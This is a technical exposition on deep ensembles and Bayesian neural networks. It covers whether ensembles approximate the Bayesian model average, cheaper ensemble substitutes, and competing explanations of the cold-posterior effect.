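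## Deep ensembles and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a non-Bayesian way to estimate uncertainty, because Bayesian neural networks were slower to train and harder to implement. Researchers have since argued about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian.

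### The recipe

The method has three steps:

1. Design the network to output a probability distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule such as the log-likelihood.
2. Train M such networks independently on all the data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different random order.
3. Average the M predicted distributions with equal weight.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend an ensemble of five networks (M = 5). They also describe an optional step, training on inputs slightly altered to raise the loss, which helped on some data sets.

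Classifiers already output probabilities, so for them only the repetition is new. For regression, each network outputs a mean μ(x) and a noise variance σ²(x), and training minimises

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The first term penalises wide error bars, and the second penalises narrow ones around a wrong mean. The ensemble's mean μ* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

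$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac1M\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

which is an aleatoric part plus an epistemic part. If three networks predict 2.0 ± 0.5, 2.6 ± 0.4 and 1.7 ± 0.6, the two parts are 0.26 and 0.14, and the ensemble predicts 2.1 ± 0.63.

Earlier researchers often trained each ensemble member on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training set. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on bootstrap samples made their networks worse. Random initialization and shuffling the data made the members different enough from one another.

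On the ten regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani used, an ensemble of five networks had a better log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight, but a lower squared error on only two. Ensembling does not account for all of the improvement in log-likelihood, because the ensemble's networks also learned a separate noise level for each input, while the dropout networks used one level for all inputs.

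The results on ImageNet isolate the effect of M.

| Networks M | Error | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | −0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | −0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | −0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | −0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | −0.789 | 0.275 |

An identity that Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use for another purpose explains the Brier scores. Let B(p) be the Brier score of prediction p on one example. Then

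$$\frac1M\sum_m B(p_m) - B(\bar p) = \sum_c \text{Var}_m\big[p_m(c)\big]$$

where c runs over the classes. The gain from averaging equals the members' disagreement, whatever the correct label is. If the variance over all possible training runs is V, a sample of M networks shows (1 − 1/M)V of it on average, so two networks give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. Setting V = 0.0466 reproduces all ten of the published Brier scores, for M from 1 to 10, to three decimals. The limit is 0.270, so no number of further networks would improve much on ten.

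### Why random starts are enough

Since the gain equals the disagreement, a good ensemble needs accurate members that make different mistakes. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured disagreement as the share of test images on which two networks predict different classes, divided by the second network's error rate. They divided by the error rate because inaccurate networks disagree more often anyway. Two identical networks score 0. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes, whose errors are independent and evenly spread, disagree on 18.9% of images and score 1.89.

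The group compared independently trained networks with networks sampled around a single solution, using dropout, a Gaussian with independent weights, a Gaussian with a few correlated directions, or steps in random directions. At similar accuracy, the independently trained networks disagreed with each other more than the networks sampled by any of these four methods. The gap was wider on harder data sets than on CIFAR-10, but even the independently trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

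The difference was also large when networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of their classes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average, was 0.384 for five independent networks, 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the correlated Gaussian and 0.034 for the independent Gaussian. Averaging many samples from a narrow Gaussian adds little because nearly all of them give the same predictions.

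That finding applies to local approximations that take little compute, not to every network reachable from one solution. A single HMC chain moved through connected regions in which predictions changed a great deal. Diversity also doesn't measure closeness to the posterior. Fort and colleagues found that minibatch sampling with cyclical steps gave less diverse functions than independent training. In the comparison with HMC, however, that sampler came slightly closer to HMC than the ensemble did.

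### The case for calling them Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, start from the model average, which is what the user wants. It is an integral over weights, and one can estimate it well without sampling from the posterior. Ordinary training estimates it from one point. If we can use only five or ten points, it is better to place them in different regions, as independent training does, because a second point near the first mostly repeats its prediction.

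They tested the argument on a one-dimensional regression problem with separate clusters of data, using 200 HMC chains as the reference. Between the clusters, an ensemble of 50 networks had error bars much like HMC's, while mean-field variational inference was far too confident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought its predictions closer to HMC's, but adding samples from the mean-field Gaussian made almost no difference.

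*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) is more formal and specifies assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method. The dispute is therefore about whether such assumptions hold for the networks people train.

### What an ensemble converges to

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove that adding members to an ensemble, unlike drawing more samples from the posterior, does not in general lead to the exact model average. If the loss has separate minima, the probability that a member ends at a given minimum is the share of random starts from which gradient descent leads there. The posterior instead weights the region around each minimum by its prior density, likelihood and volume.

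Suppose 80% of random initializations lead to region A and the rest to region B, but A holds only 10% of the posterior probability and B holds the other 90%. If networks in A give a class a probability of 0.9 and those in B give it 0.2, a large ensemble predicts about 0.76, while the Bayesian model average is 0.27. Training more members brings the ensemble closer to 0.76, not to 0.27.

An older objection, from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, is that a Bayesian average assumes that one setting of the weights is right and concentrates on it as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is right. Wilson and Izmailov reply that the members share one architecture, so a deep ensemble concentrates in the same way. But it does so only if training reaches the same function from every starting point. If two regions of equal volume and prior density differ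 in average loss by 0.001 over 50,000 examples, their posterior probabilities differ by a factor of e⁵⁰, or more than 10²¹. The ensemble still divides its members between them according to where they started. If the model is wrong, this failure to concentrate may improve the predictions.

Ensemble members can also agree where the posterior is uncertain. In linear regression with a single minimum, every member reaches that minimum, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero even with only ten noisy observations. If the training data do not affect a weight, its posterior is the prior, but weight decay pulls the weight to zero in every member. Without weight decay, the weight keeps its random starting value in each member, so its spread matches the prior only if the user drew those values from the prior. Deep networks usually disagree away from the data, but the training objective does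 not require them to.

An ensemble is a useful estimate of the Bayesian model average when computation allows only a few networks, but it is not Bayesian in one sense: it is not guaranteed to converge to that average as more networks are added.

### Randomised priors

One repair gives each member its own draw from the prior. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Pearce and colleagues, pull the weights towards that draw instead of towards zero. For regression with noise variance σ² and prior variance s², member m draws w⁰ₘ from the prior and minimises

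$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i+\varepsilon_i-f(x_i,w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2s^2}\|w-w^0_m\|^2$$

Here εᵢ is fresh noise of variance σ² added to each label, which some versions omit. If the output is linear in the weights, each solution is an exact sample from the posterior. For example, if we observe a single weight directly, with σ = s = 1, the members start with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the prior's. After ten observations, their standard deviation is 0.30, the same as the posterior's. Without the label noise, it would be 0.09.

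In 2018, Osband and colleagues introduced randomised prior functions, which add the output of a different fixed random network to each ensemble member's trainable network. These fixed networks still differ far from the data, so the members' predictions tend to differ there too. For deep networks, neither method keeps the exact guarantee, because the minimum that gradient descent reaches still depends on where it starts.

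### Noise and repulsion

A second kind of repair adds repulsion between the ensemble members. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) explains that the repulsion can act on the weights, the features, the gradients with respect to the inputs, or the functions themselves. Repulsion between weights is the weakest of these because swapping two hidden units moves a network far in weight space without changing its predictions.

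Repulsion alone does not determine which distribution the members should follow. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that exploring many solutions does not guarantee samples from the right distribution, and that plain ensembles lack the noise that Langevin samplers add for this purpose. Wild and colleagues treat both changes as terms in one objective. Instead of looking for the best weights, they look for the best distribution Q over weights, the one that minimises

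$$E_Q[\ell(w)] + \lambda D(Q,P)$$

where ℓ is the training loss, P a reference distribution such as the prior, and D a measure of the difference between Q and P. Their theory gives three kinds of ensemble:

- With λ = 0, following the gradient of this objective is the same as training a plain ensemble. The objective can have many minimisers, and the ensemble generally finds none of them.
- If D is the KL divergence, ℓ the negative log-likelihood and λ = 1, the unique minimiser is the Bayes posterior. Each member then follows gradient descent plus Langevin noise, and its distribution approaches the posterior as training time goes to infinity.
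- Adding another divergence, the maximum mean discrepancy, makes the members repel each other. They converge to a unique minimiser as both their number and the training time go to infinity, but that minimiser is no longer the Bayes posterior.

None of these results gives a rate of convergence for a deep network. Plain ensembles had the best log-likelihood on three of eight regression data sets, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two. Wild and colleagues explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. They trained 20 members by each method from the same starting points, and 16 of the 20 ended in a minimum with no other member. The noise and repulsion barely moved the members, because each stayed in the first basin it entered. With so few members, a correct limiting distribution has little practical value.

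### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a single better network does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on the original test set and about 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar images. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about what the researchers would expect from two ensembles of equal performance.

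They then tested robustness. A single network's accuracy on changed data can be predicted closely from its accuracy on familiar data, and ensembles followed the same trend. A larger network that matches an ensemble on familiar images should therefore also match it on changed ones. The same was true of log-likelihood, Brier score and a measure of calibration error. Ensembles of different architectures did no better.

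This undermines the claim that ensembles are special as predictors. The disagreement between their members has to be judged separately, because a single network has no epistemic term. Abe and colleagues' result on disagreement is more damaging. They measured a prediction's uncertainty by 1 − Σp², which is exactly the sum of the members' average uncertainty and the variance between them. The variance was higher on changed images than on familiar ones, but it was nearly the same for both kinds among images with equal average uncertainty. In an example the group worked out, exact Bayesian inference did give more variance on the unfamiliar inputs after the same adjustment.

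So a high variance adds little to what the members' own uncertainty already indicates about whether an image is unfamiliar. Disagreement may still be useful for ranking images within a group by how much another label would help, since the test compares only averages over groups. We can also compute the ensemble's variance without the correct labels, which we need to see the larger network's gains. Abe and colleagues regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, and concede that it is not always easy to train a single network that matches an ensemble. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and is strongest against using variance alone to detect unfamiliar data.

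Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that in ensembles of five and ten image classifiers, disagreement among members fell as a power law in the number of training examples.

### Costs and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation and weight storage of a single network. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) counts a separate pass for each member in training and in prediction, and a separate copy of the weights. Five ResNet-50 classifiers take about 520 megabytes, compared with 104 for one. Training the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

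| Method | Full training runs | Weights stored | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M copies | M |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | M copies | M |
| SWAG | 1 | a mean and a spread | one per sample |
| MultiSWAG | M | M means and spreads | M times the samples |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | slightly over 1 copy | M |
| MIMO | 1 | slightly over 1 copy | 1 |

Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles during one training run and save the network at the end of each cycle. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, then samples networks from it. Both take less training time than a deep ensemble, but they start from a single initialisation, and Fort and colleagues found that networks from a single run were less diverse than independently trained ones.

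MultiSWAG, from Wilson and Izmailov, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member of an ensemble. It takes no more training time than the plain ensemble and gave better log-likelihoods on blurred CIFAR-10 images, especially with few members. But Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so five members need 100 forward passes per prediction. Keeping only the mean of each Gaussian reduces this to five passes, and that version also beat the plain ensemble when there were few members.

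BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix W among all the members. Member m has two vectors, rₘ and sₘ, and multiplies W entry by entry by their outer product, so its weights are W ∘ (rₘsₘᵀ). For five members, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1.01 million parameters instead of 5 million. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains one network to classify several different images at once, with a separate output for each. To predict, the network takes copies of the same image and averages the outputs, so the whole ensemble needs only one forward pass.

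Abe and colleagues included BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Monte Carlo dropout in their robustness tests, and none did better on changed images than its accuracy on familiar images implied. For someone who only wants better probabilities, it makes sense to compare these methods with a small ensemble and a larger network, all using the same amount of computation for prediction. Someone who needs the disagreement between ensemble members has more reason to do separate training runs, and by the (1 − 1/M) rule the first few add the most.

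## The cold-posterior puzzle

Many of the methods so far are designed to approximate the Bayesian model average or are judged by how close they come to it. That only makes sense if the average itself predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that for two ordinary networks it predicted worse than a single trained network. Predictions improved when they used a "cold posterior", one much narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes.

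### What the temperature does

A cold posterior is the ordinary posterior raised to the power 1/T, where the temperature T is below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T} = e^{-U(w)/T}$$

Here U is the training loss with weight decay, the same function that HMC uses as its energy. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1.

Setting T = 0.1 raises both the likelihood and the prior to the tenth power. The likelihood has one factor per training example, so its tenth power is the likelihood of a data set with ten copies of every example, which overstates the evidence collected. The tenth power of a Gaussian prior is, up to a constant, a Gaussian with a tenth of the variance. Cooling doesn't move the posterior's peak, the MAP estimate, but all the probability concentrates there as T approaches zero.

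Variational methods usually temper only the likelihood, by multiplying the KL term in the ELBO by a number below 1. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, notes that with Gaussian priors this differs from a cold posterior only in the width of the prior. With the same prior, the two methods give different results. Suppose ten measurements average 0.5, and the noise and the prior both have standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule gives 0.45 ± 0.30 for the true value. At T = 0.1, the cold posterior gives 0.45 ± 0.10, while tempering only the likelihood gives 0.50 ± 0.10 because the prior has less influence.

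### Why T = 1 should be best

If the true weights are a random draw from the prior and the outputs follow the likelihood, then the next output, given the training data, has exactly the distribution that the Bayesian model average predicts. The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so no other prediction from the same data can have a better expected score. Wenzel and colleagues therefore reason that if a much lower temperature gives better predictions, something must be wrong with the sampling, the prior or the likelihood.

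The guarantee holds on average over true weights drawn from the prior. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that T = 1 need not be best in a particular problem, even if the model can represent the truth. Suppose a single weight w has a prior of variance 1 and is observed once with noise of variance 1. The temperature that maximizes expected log-likelihood is then ½ + w²/2, which is 0.5 if the true weight is 0 and 2.5 if it is 2. T = 1 is best only on average over the prior. An optimal temperature slightly below 1 on one data set therefore doesn't indicate a problem, but Wenzel and colleagues found optimal temperatures far below 1.

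### The 2020 experiments

The group's first network was ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. They sampled its weights with a minibatch method for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At T = 1, the average predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at temperatures below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat both the T = 1 average and the SGD network. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and the ECE. The second network, which combined convolutional and recurrent layers, classified IMDB film reviews and predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

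Other researchers had already used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues found a 2016 paper on minibatch sampling in which a programming mistake had set T to 1/√n for n training examples. A 2020 paper had used the same formula by accident, which gives T = 0.0045 for 50,000 images. In variational papers, the weight on the KL term ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001. The group knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

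### Was the sampler at fault?

Minibatch samplers are biased, so Wenzel and colleagues checked whether theirs was simulating the posterior properly. At temperature T, each component of the momentum should have variance T (with unit masses), and the average of wᵢ ∂U/∂wᵢ should equal T for every weight wᵢ. With constant step sizes and no preconditioning, 51 of 132 momentum readings for ResNet-20 were too high. The sampler passed these tests once the group added preconditioning and cyclical step sizes. They also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10, and a temperature below 1 was best at every size.

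Another test used data for which T = 1 had to be optimal. The group drew a small network from the prior, used it to label 100 random inputs, and ran inference with networks of one to three layers of ten units. HMC and the minibatch sampler agreed closely, and both gave their best predictions at T = 1.

These tests make a gross sampling error unlikely but can't rule out a subtler one. A chain that never leaves one small region can still have the right momentum readings, and a network with ten units per layer is much easier to sample than ResNet-20. Izmailov and colleagues add that minibatch samplers should tend to spread the samples too widely, which lowering T would partly correct.

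The film-review result looks especially fragile. When Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code with its default settings at T = 1, they got 85.5% accuracy instead of the 81% in the original paper. They then sampled the same kind of network with HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, and it beat both SGD and a deep ensemble, though the ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. This shows that a deep network can predict well without cooling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler, because their prior had a variance of 1/50 instead of 1.

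### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with the original code and traced it to data augmentation. They tested the network with and without random flips and crops. They also compared batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which processes each image independently of the others in its batch.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-likelihood, T = 1 | Log-likelihood, T = 0.1 |
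|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

Cooling helped by about four percentage points with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation they used.

One explanation is that data augmentation makes the usual likelihood undercount the data. The network trains on many versions of each image, but the loss averages over them and counts the image once. Wenzel and colleagues shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction and flipped half of them, which gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions. The right temperature would be 1/162, or about 0.006, if every version were as informative as a new image, and 1 if the extra versions added nothing. The actual value lies between these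 two, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

Wenzel and colleagues had considered and rejected this explanation. They showed that one can rewrite the augmented posterior as an exact Bayesian posterior with a different prior, and inferred that the number of examples needs no adjustment. But that prior depends on the training labels, so the result is Bayesian only in form. They also ran ResNet-20 without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1, while the log-likelihoods were nearly identical (−0.393 and −0.392). They called this result slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues measured 84.3% at T = 1 for nominally the same configuration, so differences of a point or two between such runs mean little.

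Nabarro and colleagues provide better evidence against the explanation. They constructed proper likelihoods for augmented data and still found that cooling helped, so an incorrect likelihood for augmented images can't be the whole cause, even though switching augmentation off removed the effect in the table.

### Curated labels

Aitchison instead proposed that the likelihood is wrong because the people who assemble image data sets leave out ambiguous pictures. The labellers of CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than excluding one, and the data set's creator then checked every label himself. ImageNet accepted an image only when several labellers agreed.

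Suppose S labellers look at an image x, and each independently picks class y with the probability p(y|x,w) that the network assigns to it. The image enters the data set only if they all agree. The probability that all of them pick y is

$$p(y \mid x,w)\times\dots\times p(y \mid x,w) = p(y \mid x,w)^S$$

The likelihood of the curated data is therefore the ordinary likelihood raised to the power S, which corresponds to tempering it with T = 1/S. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, an ordinary label favours the first by a factor of 1.5. A label that three people agreed on favours it by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

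Aitchison explains that it would be wrong to divide by the total probability of agreement, even though every image in the data set passed the test. The agreement is itself evidence about the weights, because it counts against a network whose prediction for the image is ambiguous.

The full likelihood also contains a factor for each rejected image, equal to the probability that the labellers disagreed:

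$$1-\sum_y p(y \mid x,w)^S$$

This factor resolves an objection that Wenzel and colleagues had raised to tempered likelihoods. Class probabilities raised to a power above 1 no longer sum to 1, and the group could fix this only by assigning the remainder to an extra outcome that never happens, which they considered non-Bayesian. In Aitchison's model, this outcome happens whenever the labellers disagree. But the published data sets omit the rejected images, so ordinary training leaves out the factors for those images and T = 1/S is only approximately right. In simulations with known S, the best temperature fell as S rose, roughly in proportion to 1/S.

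Aitchison tested the theory on Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. He compared a set of 12,500 random images with a curated set of the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling improved the log-likelihood and the error rate by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20% on the random one. In another test, he trained on the CIFAR-10 test images, each labelled by about 50 people. The benefit of cooling was strong with one label per image and almost disappeared with all 50. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the benefit and eventually reversed it.

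The 50-label test is weaker evidence for the curation explanation than it seems. With fifty labels, each image contributes fifty factors to the likelihood, so if the labellers agree, T = 1 already weights the image as heavily as T = 0.02 does with one label. The cold-posterior effect should then vanish whatever its cause. The Galaxy Zoo test is more informative, but images on which everyone agrees are also easy images, and the ordinary likelihood may simply overestimate the noise in their labels.

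Curation also can't cause the effect on its own. Izmailov and colleagues used the same curated photographs with and without augmentation, and cooling helped only with augmentation. The temperatures that curation predicts are also too high, since three labellers would justify T = 0.33 and T = 0.01 would require 100.

### A likelihood that expects too much noise

In regression, tempering the likelihood is the same as changing the noise level. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with variance σ² to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian with variance Tσ². Someone who assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when the real value is 0.2 can therefore correct the mistake with T = 0.04, although estimating σ properly would make the temperature unnecessary. Adlam and colleagues offered this kind of explanation for cold posteriors in 2020.

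A softmax classifier has no σ to adjust. Wilson and Izmailov had claimed in 2020 that cooling a classifier is still equivalent to an ordinary change of likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this is wrong, because the sharpened class probabilities need a new normalising sum, and that sum depends on the weights. Ng and colleagues, following earlier work, move the sum into the prior. The cold posterior is then an exact Bayesian posterior for a model with sharpened class probabilities and the prior

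$$\tilde p(w) \propto p(w)^{1/T}\prod_{n}\sum_y p(y \mid x_n,w)^{1/T}$$

For two classes at T = 0.1, the inner sum is 0.002 if the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and 0.904 if it gives one of them 0.99. Being confident rather than undecided about a training image therefore multiplies a network's prior density by about 460, whichever class it favors. This prior expresses a belief that nearly every image has an obvious label, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10.

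Kapoor and colleagues developed the argument for classifiers in 2022. They found that augmentation softens the likelihood further, which could explain why augmentation and low label noise seem to act together. According to Arbel and colleagues, modelling the label noise correctly removes part of the cold posterior effect but not all of it. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) put the belief in clear labels into the prior instead. At T = 1, without tempering, a version they could sample came close to the performance of a cold posterior, which is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from expecting less label noise.

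### Bad priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior most. They drew weights for ResNet-20 networks from it and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each network. A typical network put nearly all the images into a few classes. Averaged over 100 networks, the predictions were close to uniform, because those classes varied from network to network. Scaling each layer's prior variance to its number of inputs, a common rule for initialising networks, did not change this.

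Networks drawn from the prior are clearly a poor description of anyone's beliefs about photographs. But a network that puts every image in one class gets about 90% of the training labels wrong, so its low likelihood leaves it almost no weight in the posterior. The prior does harm only if it also gives the wrong relative weights to the networks that fit the data, and sampling networks from the prior can't test that.

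Changing the prior's width did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature was well below 1 for every variance the group tried. They also trained on smaller samples of the data, where the prior should matter most. With less data, the T = 1 posterior deteriorated much faster than SGD on film reviews but held up better than SGD on photographs, so the results were inconclusive.

Fortuin and colleagues examined the weights of networks trained by SGD and built priors to match them. In fully connected networks, the weights had heavy tails, and heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, nearby weights in a filter were correlated, and priors with such correlations improved performance but slightly increased the effect in ResNets. A poor prior may therefore explain the effect in some architectures, but this work does not explain the original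 CIFAR-10 result, which came from a ResNet.

### Underfitting

Cooling always makes the sampled networks fit the training data better on average. Let L be the total training loss without weight decay, and temper only the likelihood, so that the density is proportional to p(w)e^(−L/T). Differentiating the average of L gives

$$\frac{d\,E[L]}{d(1/T)} = -\text{Var}(L)$$

which is never positive. The improvement can be large. Under a Gaussian approximation, a network drawn from the cold posterior has a training loss that exceeds the MAP estimate's by γT/2 on average, where γ is MacKay's effective number of parameters. If 50,000 images determine 10,000 weights, the excess is 0.1 per image at T = 1 and 0.01 at T = 0.1.

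A posterior whose individual samples predict poorly is not necessarily faulty. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples predicted worse than SGD solutions, but their average predicted better. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only when the posterior as a whole underfits, meaning that another distribution over the weights would have lower loss on both the training data and new data. If a wrong prior or likelihood led to overfitting, a higher temperature would be needed instead.

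This account fits Wenzel and colleagues' observation that deeper and wider networks had lower optimal temperatures, since γ can grow with the size of the network. It also explains how augmentation, clean labels and a poor prior could all produce the cold-posterior effect. But attributing the effect to underfitting doesn't identify which part of the model to fix.

### When the approximation causes the effect

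The explanations so far have concerned parts of the model. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that cooling can help even if the prior and the likelihood are exactly right. They study linear regression, where the exact posterior is available for comparison, and approximate it with independent Gaussians. They prove that, averaged over the training inputs, this mean-field approximation gives predictions at least as much variance as the exact posterior does, despite its reputation for overconfidence.

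For example, suppose there are P weights with prior variance 1, and the coordinates of each training input are all equal, so the data determine only one direction in weight space. Suppose also that the exact posterior gives a variance of 0.01 to the prediction for an input of length 1 in that direction. The data then add 99 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) in that direction, but only 99/P to the precision of each weight taken separately. The mean-field variance of the prediction is therefore 1/(1 + 99/P), compared with the exact value of 0.01.

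| Weights P | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.51 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.912 | 0.011 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance is still close to its prior value of 1, even though the data determine the prediction precisely. A cold posterior corrects the variance without changing the mean, but it makes the approximation worse for inputs at right angles to the training data. For those inputs, the exact variance is still 1, while the mean-field approximation with two weights gives 0.02, so matching the exact posterior would take a temperature of about 50.

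Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data with 500 fixed nonlinear features. The approximation came closest to the exact predictions at temperatures below 1 on familiar inputs, and at higher temperatures, often above 1, on unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence for neural networks is only preliminary. They trained one small and one large network with IVON on a sine curve, and the large one had much wider error bars where there was training data.

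This convincingly explains the reduced KL weights in variational papers, but not the original experiments, which used sampling. It also conflicts with the usual practice of tempering only the likelihood, which moves the mean as well as shrinking the variance.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyzed the effect of likelihood tempering in wide networks. Because untempered mean-field predictions return to the prior as the width M grows, they set the temperature to T = τ/M^c, where τ and c are constants. They then compared the tempered predictions with those of the exact posterior in the infinite-width limit.

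With c = ½ and a suitable τ, the mean prediction is right, but the predictive variance is still that of the prior. With c = 1 and a suitable τ, the variance is right, but the mean is then the least-squares fit, as if there were no prior. For 10,000 hidden units, the mean is right at a temperature on the order of 0.01 and the variance at one near 0.0001. No schedule of this form gets both right. The proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer, but it gives a reason to doubt that a well-chosen KL weight restores Bayesian error bars in larger networks.

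### How much the explanations settle

The effect has more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports producing it with curation alone, with data augmentation alone, and with the prior alone. So an experiment that removes the effect by changing one factor does not show that the other two can't cause it. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also went with better performance in games played by reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Those games had no human labels to curate, so curation can't explain that result.

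The HMC results rule out the broadest reading of the 2020 paper, that the Bayes posterior of a deep network is inherently worse than SGD. At T = 1, the posterior beat SGD on both photographs and film reviews when the likelihood was well defined. However, Izmailov and colleagues varied the temperature under HMC only on the film reviews and, with a small fully connected network, on handwritten digits, not on CIFAR-10. They also ran HMC without augmentation, although most people use it in practice. Their HMC average reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10, whereas Wenzel and colleagues' SGD network reached 92.2% with augmentation and somewhat more training images. There is still no generally accepted likelihood for training with augmentation, and until there is one, there is no particular reason to treat T = 1 as correct in that setting.

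### Choosing a temperature

People usually tune T by sampling at several temperatures and comparing scores on validation data. Ng and colleagues avoid the repeated sampling by treating T as one more parameter. They sharpen the class probabilities by a factor 1/T (or, in regression, multiply the noise variance by T) and use SGD to maximise the training log-likelihood over T and the weights together, stopping when validation performance no longer improves. They then sample once at the resulting temperature. They report that the method does about as well as a search over nine temperatures and takes a fraction of the computation. Temperature scaling also fits a temperature, but it adjusts the outputs of a network whose weights are already fixed. Ng and colleagues found that fitting the weights and T jointly was essential to getting a good temperature for sampling.

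They also use a result from singular learning theory to explain why no universal value exists. For a large number of examples N, the expected test loss of the averaged prediction is approximately

$$L_{\min} + \frac{1}{N}\Big[T\big(\lambda-\nu(T)\big)+\nu(T)\Big]$$

where L_min is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can reach, λ is the learning coefficient, and ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood varies over the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal half the number of weights. T then cancels, and the temperature hardly matters once there are plenty of data. For neural networks, nobody knows how ν depends on T, so the formula can't supply the best value.

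The best temperature also depends on the metric used to judge the model. In *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, Pitas and Arbel (2023) tested Laplace approximations on realistic classifiers and found that the coldest setting often had the highest accuracy. Where a warmer setting improved calibration, it lowered accuracy. Tuning the temperature for accuracy can therefore remove the uncertainty that was the reason for using a Bayesian network.

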